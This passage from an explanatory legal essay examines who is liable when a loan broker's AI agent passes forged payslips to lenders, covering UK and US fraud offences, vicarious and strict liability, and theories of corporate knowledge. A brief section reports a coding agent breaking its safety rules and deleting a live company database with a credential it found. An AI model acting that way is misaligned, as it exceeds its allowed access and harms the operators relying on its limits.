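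The UK has made one kind of failure to take precautions a crime. Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* created the offence of failure to prevent fraud, which came into force on 1 September 2025 (Pump Court, *Failure to prevent fraud*, 2025). A large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits a listed fraud offence intending to benefit the organisation or, in some circumstances, its clients. Prosecutors do not have to show that any manager knew about the fraud.

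An organisation is large if it met at least two of three conditions in the previous financial year: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet total above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. Many loan brokers are too small to qualify. An associated person is an employee, an agent, a subsidiary, or anyone else who performs services for the organisation or on its behalf.

The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud by its associates, or that it was reasonable to have none. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) calls failure to prevent fraud a strict liability offence. The defence makes the offence work more like negligence with the burden of proof reversed.

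Variant D fits the offence well. Suppose a broker's employee, who earns a commission on each loan, forges payslips for customers and feeds them to the agent. The employee is an associated person and commits fraud by false representation. Even if the employee's motive is purely selfish, the Home Office's official guidance on the offence, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), treats a salesperson's commission as evidence of an intention to benefit the company, because the salesperson gains only if the company does. If the lender later reclaimed its fee, that would probably not help the broker, since the relevant intention under the guidance is the one at the time of the fraud. If the employee forged the payslips purely as a favour to a customer, the provision on benefits to clients could apply instead. The broker might escape liability if the employee used the public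 website at home to apply for a personal loan, because an employer is not liable for what an employee does in a private capacity.

A customer who forges payslips is usually outside the offence. Customers receive services from the broker and do not perform services for it, so they are not associated persons. The AI agent is not an associated person either, despite being called an agent, because the Act requires a "person" who commits a fraud offence.

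A company can still be liable for the offence when a customer forges a document, if an employee helps. In one Home Office example, a company wants a bank loan to buy equipment. Its employee drafts a letter promising future orders from a client, and the client signs it despite closing down. The client commits the fraud and the employee assists, so the company could be liable.

A clerk at the broker might also commit the fraud personally by approving an application while aware that the salary might be false. WilmerHale warn that an employee who understands an AI system's limits and approves its statement without checking may appear to have chosen to take a known risk. A prosecutor would still have to prove to the criminal standard that the clerk was dishonest, and trusting the agent too much is not dishonest.

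Reasonable procedures would probably include some checking of the agent's work. WilmerHale recommends that a human verify external statements against their sources before release, and that companies keep prompts, drafts and approval records. The Home Office expects an organisation to document any decision not to guard against a risk, with the name and position of whoever authorised it. Such a record would be awkward for the deployer in Variant C. But the Act concerns procedures against fraud by associates, so a broker could satisfy it by supervising its staff closely while doing little about forged documents from customers. The penalty is a fine, which does not repay the lender.

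### Other duties to check

Laws against money laundering come closer to requiring checks on customers. Under the UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017, banks and other regulated businesses must verify a customer's identity using documents or information from a reliable source independent of the customer. A passport counts even if the customer provides it, because an official body issued it. American banks must have procedures that let them form a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity. These rules generally cover the bank that lends the money, but whether they cover a particular broker depends on its business.

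These identity checks would help catch a user who applied under a false name, but they would do little to catch one who gave a real name and an invented salary, because they don't verify income. A lender could still cite them in a negligence case as evidence that verifying information through an independent source is a normal business practice.

English judges have been unwilling to turn a bank's duty of care into a general duty to protect customers from fraud. In the UK Supreme Court case *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), a fraudster posed as an operative of the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, working with the National Crime Agency. The fraudster persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 from her Barclays account to two accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She argued that Barclays should have held back the payments if it had reasonable grounds to believe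 they were part of a fraud against her.

The court rejected that argument. Lord Leggatt wrote that a bank's duty to carry out its customer's payment instructions "is strict" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Quincecare Duty Recast by the Supreme Court*, 2023). An earlier case, *Quincecare*, had recognised a duty to hold back suspicious payments. Maitland Chambers' *The Supreme Court hand down a landmark judgment* explains that the court treated this duty as ordinary agency law. It protects a customer whose agent, such as a dishonest director, gives an instruction without real authority, so it did not apply to Philipp, who had given the instructions herself. The court did let her pursue a separate claim that Barclays was too slow in trying to recall the money, as the law firm Travers Smith notes.

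*Philipp* doesn't rule out a broker's duty to the lender, though it doesn't help the lender establish one. A broker would cite the case as a warning against making businesses police their customers' instructions. But Philipp was the victim of the fraud and argued that her bank should have disobeyed her, whereas the broker's customer is the fraudster and the victim is someone else. A broker also has no strict duty to send lenders whatever its customers upload.

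The EU AI Act's rule on input data was not written with forgery in mind and offers little protection against it. Article 26 applies to deployers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. To the extent that deployers control the input data, they must ensure that the data are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. A forged payslip is relevant to a loan application even though it is false. The broker may also argue that the customer controls the payslip, or that an agent which only fills in and forwards forms does not assess anyone's credit. Another part of Article 26 may be more useful to a lender looking for evidence, because it requires deployers to keep a system's logs for at least six months where they control them. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed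 in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

### Cost and open-ended liability

Checking costs money and takes time, and much of that burden would fall on honest customers. If 1% of the broker's 10,000 monthly applications contain a forgery, 9,900 customers would pay higher fees or wait longer because of the other 100. People with several employers or irregular wages might wait longest, because their income is hardest to confirm.

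Negligence law does not require every possible check, though. Under Hand's formula, a deployer need not take a precaution that costs more than the losses it prevents. The broker could use quick automated checks on most applications and ring the employer only when it finds something suspicious. How sensible that is depends on how many forgeries the quick checks catch and how many genuine payslips they reject.

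Hindsight is a harder problem. A court sees the one application that went wrong, where a phone call would have taken little effort, and may forget the thousands of calls that would have found no problem. Clear professional standards would reduce this risk. Mishcon de Reya expect guidance on AI from bodies such as the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors to influence how courts assess liability in those professions. Until loan brokers have an equivalent, they must guess what a court would consider reasonable.

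The broker and the lender may also both call the same payroll office to check the same thing. It would be cheaper for them to agree which one checks, and a court should be slow to help a lender that accepted that job in its contract and then neglected it.

*Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the classic warning about open-ended liability, also involved a lender misled by false figures. Auditors certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer whose staff had entered fictitious assets in its books. A finance company lent money relying on the certificate and lost it when the importer failed. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim. Chief Judge Cardozo feared exposing auditors to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

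The broker's potential liability is more limited than the auditors' was. The auditors did not know who would rely on their certificate or for how much, whereas the broker's agent sends an application for a stated sum to a lender it has chosen. The broker can owe a duty to that lender without owing one to investors who later buy the loan, and without the developer of the underlying model owing one too. A&O Shearman expects duties on developers of general-purpose models to be very rare, partly because English courts are so reluctant to recognise a duty to an indeterminate class.

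Even a duty owed only to known lenders could ruin a small broker, because one flaw in its agent might let through hundreds of forgeries before anyone noticed. Two hundred bad loans of $20,000 each would total $4 million. Insurance could cover some of that, and the broker could negotiate a cap on its liability to lenders, but the cap does not bind a victim who never signed the contract.

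## The view that the deployer answers whatever its fault

A broker that takes every reasonable precaution will still pass on some forgeries, and on the widest of the four views it must pay for the losses they cause. Lawyers call this strict liability. The lender would have to prove that the agent submitted a false application and that this caused the loss, but what the broker knew, suspected or checked would not matter.

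The main argument for this view is that the broker runs the agent for profit, and forged applications are a predictable cost of doing so. The broker can also spread that cost by adding it to its fees or insuring against it. If each of the 100 forged applications a month led to a lost loan of $20,000, the total would be $2 million, or $200 for each of the broker's 10,000 monthly applications. The true figure would be lower, because lenders reject some forgeries and recover part of some loans. A landlord with one flat who is deceived by a forged reference cannot spread the loss in this way.

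Under strict liability, the broker also gains nothing from ignorance, because it pays the same whether or not anyone reads the agent's log. Courts don't have to work out what the staff believed. The law already puts some fraud losses on businesses without proof of fault. For example, British banks must reimburse customers who are tricked into sending money to scammers.

### Employers, employees and software

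Employers have long faced a form of strict liability for their staff. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), the managing clerk at a firm of solicitors tricked a client into signing her property over to him. The House of Lords held the firm liable, although its owner neither knew of the fraud nor gained from it.

English courts now ask whether the relationship was employment or something close to it, and whether the wrong was closely connected with what the employee was authorised to do. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor leaked the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The Supreme Court held that the employer was not vicariously liable, because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta. The employee in Variant D, who handles loan applications and forges payslips to earn commission, looks more like the solicitors' clerk than the auditor. The lender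 would probably win against the broker, even if the broker had supervised the employee carefully.

In the other variants the forger is a customer, and the only "employee" who handled the payslips may be software. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejects vicarious liability for an AI system's own acts, with the odd result that a broker can reduce its legal exposure by automating a job. Suppose a human clerk carelessly forwards payslips with impossible tax figures. If the clerk owed the lender a duty of care, the broker is liable for the clerk's negligence. If the broker replaces the clerk with an agent that makes the same mistake, the lender must prove that the broker itself was careless in setting up or supervising the agent.

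Parliament could remove that advantage by treating a business's AI system as an employee for this purpose. But the broker would not be liable for every forgery, because vicarious liability depends on a wrong by the employee. A careful clerk deceived by the flawless payslips in Variant A has done nothing wrong, so the broker would not be liable if its software were deceived in the same way. In Variant B, a court would very likely find that a clerk who noticed the mismatch and submitted the form anyway had been careless.

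### Duties that a business cannot hand over

The taskforce's final statement added a route to liability that was not in its draft, the breach of a "non-delegable" duty. A business that owes such a duty can give the work to someone else but remains responsible for the result. According to Mishcon de Reya, the business is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm it had to prevent, even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) lists an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, a hospital's duty in treating patients, and duties over work that endangers people on a highway.

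The statement's example is an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care the trust has taken on. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) point out in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* that the trust could still ask a court to make the developer contribute to the damages.

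They also note that such duties are rare, and cite *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), which arose from a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The Supreme Court looked for a claimant who was especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection and had no control over how the defendant carried out its duty. A commercial lender hardly fits that description, since it can itself refuse an application or ring the employer.

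The rule could matter more if somebody sent a care home's AI agent a forged doctor's letter doubling a resident's medication, and the agent changed the record. The home could not defend itself by saying that its software supplier should have caught the forgery. But liability in *Woodland* also required negligence by whoever did the delegated work, so it is unclear whether a court would hold the home liable if the letter would have deceived any careful nurse.

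### When an employee's crime is also the company's

American federal law applies a similar principle to crime. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a railroad's managers paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The railroad argued that convicting it would punish innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, partly because it thought punishing only individuals would leave the law with little control over companies.

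Under the modern rule, a company is guilty if an employee of any rank commits a crime within the scope of the job, intending at least partly to benefit the company. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local tourism association. The agent's managers had forbidden this, but the appeals court upheld the company's conviction.

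In Variant D, the broker's employee commits wire fraud by sending forged payslips to a lender through the agent. If the employee wanted the broker to earn its fee, the broker can be guilty of the same fraud even though no manager knew. Good anti-fraud procedures might persuade prosecutors not to charge the broker, or might reduce its fine, but they are not a defence to wire fraud. They are a defence to the British offence of failure to prevent fraud. The broker would have a better defence if the employee took a bribe from the borrower and did not care about the fee. In *Standard Oil Company of Texas v. United States* (1962), an appeals court reversed a company's convictions because its employees had acted to benefit an outsider.

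English law is narrower. Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act makes a company guilty of an economic crime that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A junior clerk's forgery would not make the company guilty under that section. Neither country's rule makes the broker guilty when a customer deceives both the staff and the software, because both rules require a guilty person inside the company.

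### Laws that remove one excuse

Several recent measures sound like strict liability but do not go that far. The clearest example is California's AB 316, enacted as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. It rules out only the argument that AI "autonomously caused the harm", and defendants can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability for any harm associated with AI. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis for legislators, suggests otherwise. In its example, a company skips safety tests on navigation software and a car using it hits a pedestrian, who must still prove every element of negligence. The analysis also notes that no court had tested the defence that the AI acted autonomously, so the law blocks an argument that might have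 failed anyway.

In Variant B, a Californian broker could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose to submit the application despite the mismatch. It could still argue that it had taken reasonable care or that the forger caused the loss. If a court found the broker negligent, the lender could collect the forger's share of the loss from the broker too, because defendants in California are generally jointly liable for economic losses.

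The four UK regulators for competition and consumer protection, financial services, data protection and communications issued a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) on 30 October 2026. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) concerns personal AI agents, which carry out tasks for individual consumers, and how existing laws and regulations apply to them. A joint statement cannot create a new liability. In a letter of 16 November (DRCF, 2026), the same regulators told ministers what they expect of firms launching such agents.

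The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), one of the four, had taken a stronger position in March. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate consumers. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain on 24 November, the CMA (2026) repeated that the ordinary consumer rules apply.

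The CMA's comparison of AI agents with employees is compatible with the taskforce's rejection of vicarious liability for AI. Consumer law puts duties directly on the business, so the CMA does not need to show that the agent did wrong. If a fraudster fed a forged offer to a price-comparison agent and the agent recommended it, the CMA could pursue the comparison business for misleading consumers. A lender deceived by forged payslips is not a consumer, so the CMA's guidance gives it no comparable protection.

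Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, has also rejected the idea that an AI agent can take the blame. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he told a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when AI companies claimed a system had escaped human control, audit trails later showed it had been following someone's instructions. Five days later, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026) reported an industry-wide inquiry into the possible dangers of AI labs' technology to consumers.

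Brinsa describes Ferguson's position as an enforcement instinct with no rule, statute or court decision behind it. Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case made a supplier's liability depend on what it knew or had reason to know, so his position is not a call for strict liability. His remarks in Austin do not settle the payslip case, because the agent had instructions from both the user, who told it to apply for a loan using false documents, and the broker, who set it up to submit whatever arrived.

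Brinsa's main example shows why the second instruction matters. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, broke its written safety rules and deleted the company's live database in about nine seconds. It could do so because it had found a credential that let it delete the data. The broker likewise gave its agent the power to submit applications without review. That is a good reason to examine the broker's choices, but doing so means asking whether the broker was at fault.

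### Product liability and purely financial loss

Product liability is closer to true strict liability, because an injured person must prove that a product was defective but not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not for purely financial loss. A lender that loses $20,000 to forged payslips has no claim under it, both because it is a company and because it lost only money. A private landlord who loses rent after accepting a forged reference has no claim either. The directive is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, so a broker that bought its agent would usually not be liable under it. A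 claimant would also struggle to show that software was defective merely because it accepted a flawless forgery.

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 offers even less. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Act currently covers AI only when a manufacturer builds it into a physical product, such as a robot. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Law Commission plans to consult on whether the definition of a product should include software.

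### Proposals to go further

Ayres and Balkin describe AI programs as "risky agents without intentions" and propose objective standards for them. These include negligence, strict liability and a presumption that people intend the foreseeable consequences of what they do. Ayres and Balkin argue that many legal requirements about a person's state of mind exist to protect human freedom. In American defamation law, for instance, a public figure must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth, so that fear of being sued does not silence people. Software has no freedom to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. The argument is weaker for the people behind the software, since a broker that fears liability may turn away honest customers with unusual payslips.

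Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, introduced in 2025, would make developers of certain AI models strictly liable to people other than the user when a model does something that would be a tort or crime if a human did it. Many torts and crimes require a mental state, so in those cases a court would have to impute one to the software.

Imputing a mental state to the software would often help the defendant when the input is forged. A human who honestly believed the payslips in Variant A would be innocent, and so would software judged as a human. In Variant B, imputation would hurt the defendant only if the court decided that a person who recorded the mismatch must have suspected forgery rather than a payroll mistake. Also, the Rhode Island bill is aimed at developers, so it would not cover a broker that merely bought its agent.

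Krook proposes new criminal offences. Users would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and would commit a separate offence if they knowingly bypassed an AI system's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. The safeguards offence could cover a user who tells an agent a false story to get past its refusal to help. It would add little in the case of the payslip forger, who is already guilty of fraud.

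Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI Crime': The Deterrence Turn*, consider cases where an AI system does something that would be a crime for a human, but no human deserves the blame. They argue that in such cases the law should shift its focus from retribution to deterrence. The payslip fraud is an easier case in their terms, since the forger plainly deserves blame. Their argument supports liability for the broker only if punishing the forger does not deter enough fraud, which may be true where forgers are hard to find.

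Holding deployers liable would also not settle who pays further up the supply chain. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. A broker that paid the lender under a strict rule could try to recover some of the money from its supplier, but would need a contract or some other legal basis.

### The deployer as another victim

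The obvious objection is that the user chose to commit the crime and also lied to the broker. Making even a careful broker pay seems to hold one victim responsible for the harm to another.

Supporters can reply that a court can order the broker to pay $20,000 without blaming it, because the court may only be deciding which of two innocent businesses bears a loss that the guilty person will not repay. English judges have reasoned this way for centuries. In *Hern v Nichols*, decided around 1700, a merchant's overseas representative deceived a buyer about some silk. Chief Justice Holt held the merchant liable, reasoning that "somebody must be a loser by this deceit" and that the loser should be the person who had trusted the deceiver rather than a stranger.

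Holt's reasoning fits Variant D, where the broker hired the forger and gave the forger access to the agent. It is less persuasive when the forger is a customer, because the broker and the lender both trusted the forger. The lender also works for profit, can insure against fraud and can charge enough interest to cover some bad loans. If those are good reasons to make the broker pay, they are equally good reasons to leave the loss with the lender. They favour the victim over the deployer much more clearly when the victim is the landlord with one flat.

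The reply also does not justify a criminal conviction. A conviction is a declaration that the defendant did something blameworthy, and a careful broker deceived by a flawless forgery has not. A legislature that wanted such a broker to bear the loss could require it to compensate the victim without making it criminally liable.

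## Whether what the agent notices counts as what the deployer knows

Unless liability is strict, a claim against the broker usually depends on what the broker knew or should have known. In Variant B the only warning about the mismatched tax figures is a line in the agent's log, which nobody reads.

The broker knew about the mismatch when it sent the form only if that line counts as the broker's knowledge. If it doesn't, a claim that requires knowledge fails whichever test the court applies. Wilful blindness fails too, because it requires the broker to have suspected something and avoided confirming it. This question will decide more cases as deployers hand more checking to software, because more warnings will then exist only as data. It matters less in negligence, where failing to read the log may itself be the fault.

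Even if the lender won on this point, it could still lose the case, because the mismatch might be only a payroll error. Its case would be much stronger if the log recorded that the employer had closed two years before the date on the payslip.

### If a clerk had noticed

A company has no mind, so courts treat some of what its people know as known to the company. American lawyers call this imputation. DeMott (2003) explains in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* that imputation helps to settle a principal's rights and obligations towards the outsiders with whom an agent deals. Section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* covers facts that the agent "knows or has reason to know", if they are material to the agent's duties. A federal appeals court has called the general rule "axiomatic", in an opinion extracted by the American Law Institute.

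If a clerk whose job is to check payslips sees the mismatch and sends the application, the broker has notice of the mismatch, even if the clerk tells nobody. The broker would probably not have notice if a receptionist glanced at the same payslip on a desk, because checking payslips is not part of a receptionist's job.

Loewenstein (2013), in *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement*, describes an exception for agents whose conduct is entirely adverse to the principal. Section 5.04 applies it to an agent who intends to act solely for their own purposes or somebody else's. The usual reason for the exception is that an agent who is cheating the company will not tell it.

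In Variant D, the employee forges payslips to earn commission, but the broker earns a fee on the same loans. The employee is therefore not acting solely for themselves, and the broker has notice of the forgery. Even if the employee took a bribe and cared nothing for the broker's fee, the lender could still rely on Section 5.04, which preserves imputation where it is needed to protect an outsider who dealt with the company in good faith.

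### Why imputation stops at software

The clerk's knowledge counts as the broker's because the clerk is a person, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) recognises only persons as agents. Its commentary describes computer programs as, "at present", instrumentalities of the people who use them.

Sending the application is the broker's own act, because the broker did it with its own tool. But the broker does not know about the mismatch the tool registered, because no person checked. This result is awkward, because a company that replaces a clerk with software acts as it did before but no longer has the knowledge it would have had through the clerk.

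Courts sometimes treat a company as having notice of a document that nobody there read. If the employer's payroll office writes to the broker's lending team to say that the payslips are fake, the broker may well have notice even if the letter stays unopened. But that rule concerns messages sent to inform the company. A user who uploads forged payslips is trying to deceive the broker, and the agent's log is the broker's own record, not a message from an outsider.

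### The English search for the right human

English criminal law has traditionally applied the "directing mind" rule, under which a company has a guilty state of mind only if one of the few people who control it has one. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a shop charged full price for washing powder that a poster advertised at a discount, after its manager failed to check the stock. The House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among hundreds was not the company's directing mind, so the manager's failure was not the company's own.

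*Meridian* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand to the Privy Council, was more flexible. A statute required investors to disclose a large shareholding as soon as they knew they had it. Meridian's investment managers bought such a stake without telling the board. Lord Hoffmann held that the company knew what the manager with authority to buy the shares knew, because the disclosure duty would otherwise reward boards for supervising their staff poorly. A lender's lawyer could make the same argument about a broker that supervises its software poorly. But *Meridian* concerned a human's knowledge, and the argument depends on the purpose of the particular statute.

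Parliament has since widened the criminal rule to cover economic crimes by senior managers, and in 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend this to all offences. "Senior manager" includes people who play a significant role in running a substantial part of the business. The change means that more people's crimes count against the company, but a senior manager who has never seen the log entry has committed no crime. The civil law of dishonesty does not solve this problem, because under *Stanford v. HSBC* somebody inside the company must also have suspected the truth.

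### Adding up what several people know

Some American courts let prosecutors combine the knowledge of different employees. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). James McDonough visited the same branch of the bank 31 times. Each time, he handed one teller between two and four cheques and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank failed to report these transactions, although the law required it to report cash transactions of that size.

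The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". Under this instruction, if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, another knew a second part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this would convict it merely for poor internal communications. The appeals court upheld the instruction, reasoning that companies divide information among their departments and should not be able to plead innocence on that ground.

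The decision is narrower than its best-known passage suggests. To convict, jurors had to find, in addition to combined knowledge of the rule, either that an employee wilfully failed to file the reports or that the bank's failure resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". The prosecution also had little need to combine employees' knowledge, since there was evidence that two head tellers knew both what McDonough was doing and that the bank had to report it. Elliott's *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* describes McDonough as using a different teller for each sum under $10,000, which would have made combining the tellers' knowledge essential, but the court's opinion describes a single teller paying out a single sum.

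According to Elliott, most federal appeals courts have adopted the doctrine but rarely apply it. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected it in a 2010 False Claims Act case, holding that a jury could not find knowledge by adding together innocent pieces of knowledge. Elliott illustrates the danger with a tax firm where an employee files a return containing false information while the colleague who knows it is false is at home sick. On a broad reading of the doctrine, the firm has knowingly filed a false return.

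A loan broker could face the same problem. One clerk might know that the employer named on a payslip has closed, while another knows that a customer has just submitted a payslip from that employer. Pooling the clerks' knowledge would give the broker strong reason to suspect a forgery, even if neither clerk suspected one. The pool would not include the agent's log, because the judge's instruction covered only what employees knew. To combine a clerk's knowledge with an unread log entry, a prosecutor would have to ask the court to extend the doctrine from employees to software.

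Elliott would have the court examine whether the company had built a system able to take in the information the law required and act on it, rather than imagine one mind made out of many. In Variant B, the broker's system gathers the information, but nobody has the job of using it. For a general crime such as fraud, Elliott suggests comparing the company's checks with the best practice of its industry and considering how much got past them, and how consistently. That inquiry is sensible, but it measures the quality of the broker's controls, so it is closer to a test of negligence than of knowledge.

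### The programmer's state of mind

The best-known case on what a company knows when its software acts alone is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's highest court. In April 2017 a fault stopped Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange from receiving outside price data. B2C2's trading program then sold ether for bitcoin at roughly 250 times the market rate, using a fallback price that its programmer had set for when data ran short. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

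Quoine argued that the buyers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 knew it. Nobody at B2C2 was watching when the trades went through, so the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from the writing of the program until the contracts were made. They asked whether the programmer had known that anyone accepting such a price would have to be mistaken, and had set out to exploit that. They found that the programmer had not, and B2C2 won on the contract claim. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have considered what an honest trader would have realised on learning of the prices.

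Under the majority's approach, what the broker knew depends on what was known by whoever told the agent to record mismatches and carry on. That person had never heard of this customer, but might have known that payslips with a certain defect are almost always forged and decided that the agent should submit them anyway. Their knowledge would then cover every application with that defect, including this one. If they never thought about mismatches, the broker would know nothing. Lord Mance's approach favours the lender more, because a clerk who saw the figures would at least have had questions.

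*Quoine* fits AI agents imperfectly. B2C2's program was deterministic, so it did exactly what its programmer had written, and the trial judge expressly left more autonomous systems for later cases. The broker's agent may have no written rule for mismatches. The developer trained the model, the broker gave it general instructions, and its decision to submit resulted from both the training and the instructions. The engineers at both companies may never have formed a view about tax figures.

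### Treating systems as part of the company's mind

In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis (2020) fears that companies will become increasingly immune from liability as they move decisions from employees to algorithms. To prevent this, he argues, the law must sometimes treat a company as if it "knows" information stored on its servers and "intends" what its automated systems decide. He builds on the extended mind thesis in philosophy, which is that a mind can include outside aids that sufficiently assist thought. In the standard example, from Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man called Otto has Alzheimer's disease and consults addresses in his notebook as other people consult their memories.

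The example supports a narrower rule than "stored on their servers" might suggest. Otto's notebook is part of his mind because he relies on it. A log that nobody opens and no other program uses is more like a notebook forgotten in a drawer. The broker would be in a worse position if its software charged a higher fee on applications with mismatched figures, because it would then be using the information for its own profit and could hardly deny having it.

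Elise Bant, an Australian legal scholar, locates a company's state of mind in its conduct rather than in the information it stores. Under her theory of "systems intentionality", a court can infer what a company intended from what the systems it adopts and runs, including automated ones, are designed to do. Members of the High Court of Australia discussed this approach sympathetically in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). A college that relied on government-funded student loans had removed two safeguards from its enrolment process, one of which was a phone call to check that new students were genuine and suitable. Enrolments and profits rose, and many students ended up with debts for courses they never took. The court upheld a finding of unconscionable conduct, but the case concerned a consumer protection statute and did not require a general theory of corporate minds.

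The college's conduct closely resembles Variant C, where the broker's staff switch off a check that catches forgeries. Variant B is less clear on Bant's theory, because the same log could belong to different systems. Engineers may have added the log to trace software faults, and it would then show little about the broker's attitude to fraud. If the broker designed the log to record signs of forgery and set the agent to submit every application regardless, a court could infer that the broker was content to pass forgeries on.

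Gervais and Nay would attribute an AI system's conduct to the people or companies behind it, without treating the system as a legal person. They propose five factors for deciding when to treat that conduct as intentional: how independently the system acts, whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. The answer can differ between areas of law, so a court might attribute intent to a deployer in a negligence or contract dispute but not in a prosecution.

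In a test of persistence, an agent had to build a web server despite deliberately introduced failures such as missing software and corrupted settings. It never switched to a different goal in 50 trials. This result makes it harder for a broker to claim surprise that an agent told to submit applications kept submitting them, but it does not show that the broker knew anything about a particular payslip.

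Gervais and Nay also suggest that courts may infer guilty knowledge when a deployer deliberately does not test an opaque system in a high-risk setting. That goes further than *Global-Tech*, because a deployer can worry that the agent may sometimes miss forgeries without believing that any particular payslip is forged.

Mukherjee and Chang's proposal needs the least new law. They would use an AI system's objectives as evidence of the purpose of the humans responsible for it, its predictions and logged warnings as evidence of what those humans could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of their care. They compare a developer whose system logged a risk with a drug company whose own clinical data predicted a side effect, because neither can credibly call the harm unforeseeable.

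The same reasoning applies to a deployer, and it gives the lender good evidence in Variant B. That evidence proves constructive knowledge, meaning what the broker would have learned from a reasonable inquiry. Constructive knowledge is enough for negligence and for rules that cover a person with "reason to know", but not for an offence that requires actual knowledge.

### Perrier's formula

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to put a number on corporate knowledge. The idea is that a company knows a fact to the extent that it can establish it quickly and reliably. Each procedure for checking a fact receives a score:

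score = (1 + T/τ)⁻¹ × (1 − total error)

T is the time the check takes, and τ is a reference time, a reasonable wait in the circumstances. The total error combines the chances that retrieval misses the right information, that an AI model misstates it, and that the final verification goes wrong. If these errors are independent, the total is one minus the product of the three success rates.

Suppose the broker can query a payroll database in 2 seconds, with a reference time of 60 seconds. Retrieval fails 2% of the time, generation adds no error because no model generates any text, and verification fails 5% of the time. The total error is 1 − (0.98 × 1 × 0.95), or 6.9%. The speed factor is 1 ÷ (1 + 2/60), or about 0.97. Multiplying 0.97 by 0.931 gives a score of about 0.90. If the same search takes an hour, the speed factor falls to 1/61 and the score to about 0.015.

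The company's overall score for a fact is the best score among all the checks available to it. If that score reaches a threshold, which depends on the legal context, the company counts as able to know the fact. Perrier then connects the scores to the legal categories:

- **Actual knowledge** requires the company to have run a check that scores above a high threshold.
- **Constructive knowledge** requires only that such a check was available.
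- **Recklessness** means relying on a check despite clear evidence that it is unreliable.
- **Negligence** means failing to build systems that could establish important facts.

Under the formula, the broker in Variant B has actual knowledge of the mismatch if the check is fast and reliable, because the agent has already run it, even though no human has seen the result. This conclusion goes much further than the one Mukherjee and Chang draw from the same log.

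Perrier illustrates wilful blindness with a company that could run an easy, accurate check but deliberately does not. In one example, a regulator warns a financial firm about transaction patterns that suggest sanctions evasion. A query would find them in seconds, but a senior manager tells staff to run no new searches until the next audit. Other examples include filtering out alerts from a reliable compliance model and keeping incriminating documents where the company's search tools cannot find them.

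The score measures how easy the check would have been, not the belief or the deliberate avoidance that *Global-Tech* requires, so the formula contributes less to these examples than it seems to. Ease is useful evidence, since a manager who forbids a two-second query needs a good explanation, but the main evidence of deliberate avoidance is the manager's order. Perrier also joins low cost and high reliability with "and/or", although the score approaches 1 only when a check has both.

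The choice of reference time can decide the outcome, as these scores show. All of them assume the same 6.9% error.

| Check | Time taken | Reference time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database query | 2 seconds | 60 seconds | 0.90 |
| Phone call to the employer | 5 minutes | 60 seconds | 0.16 |
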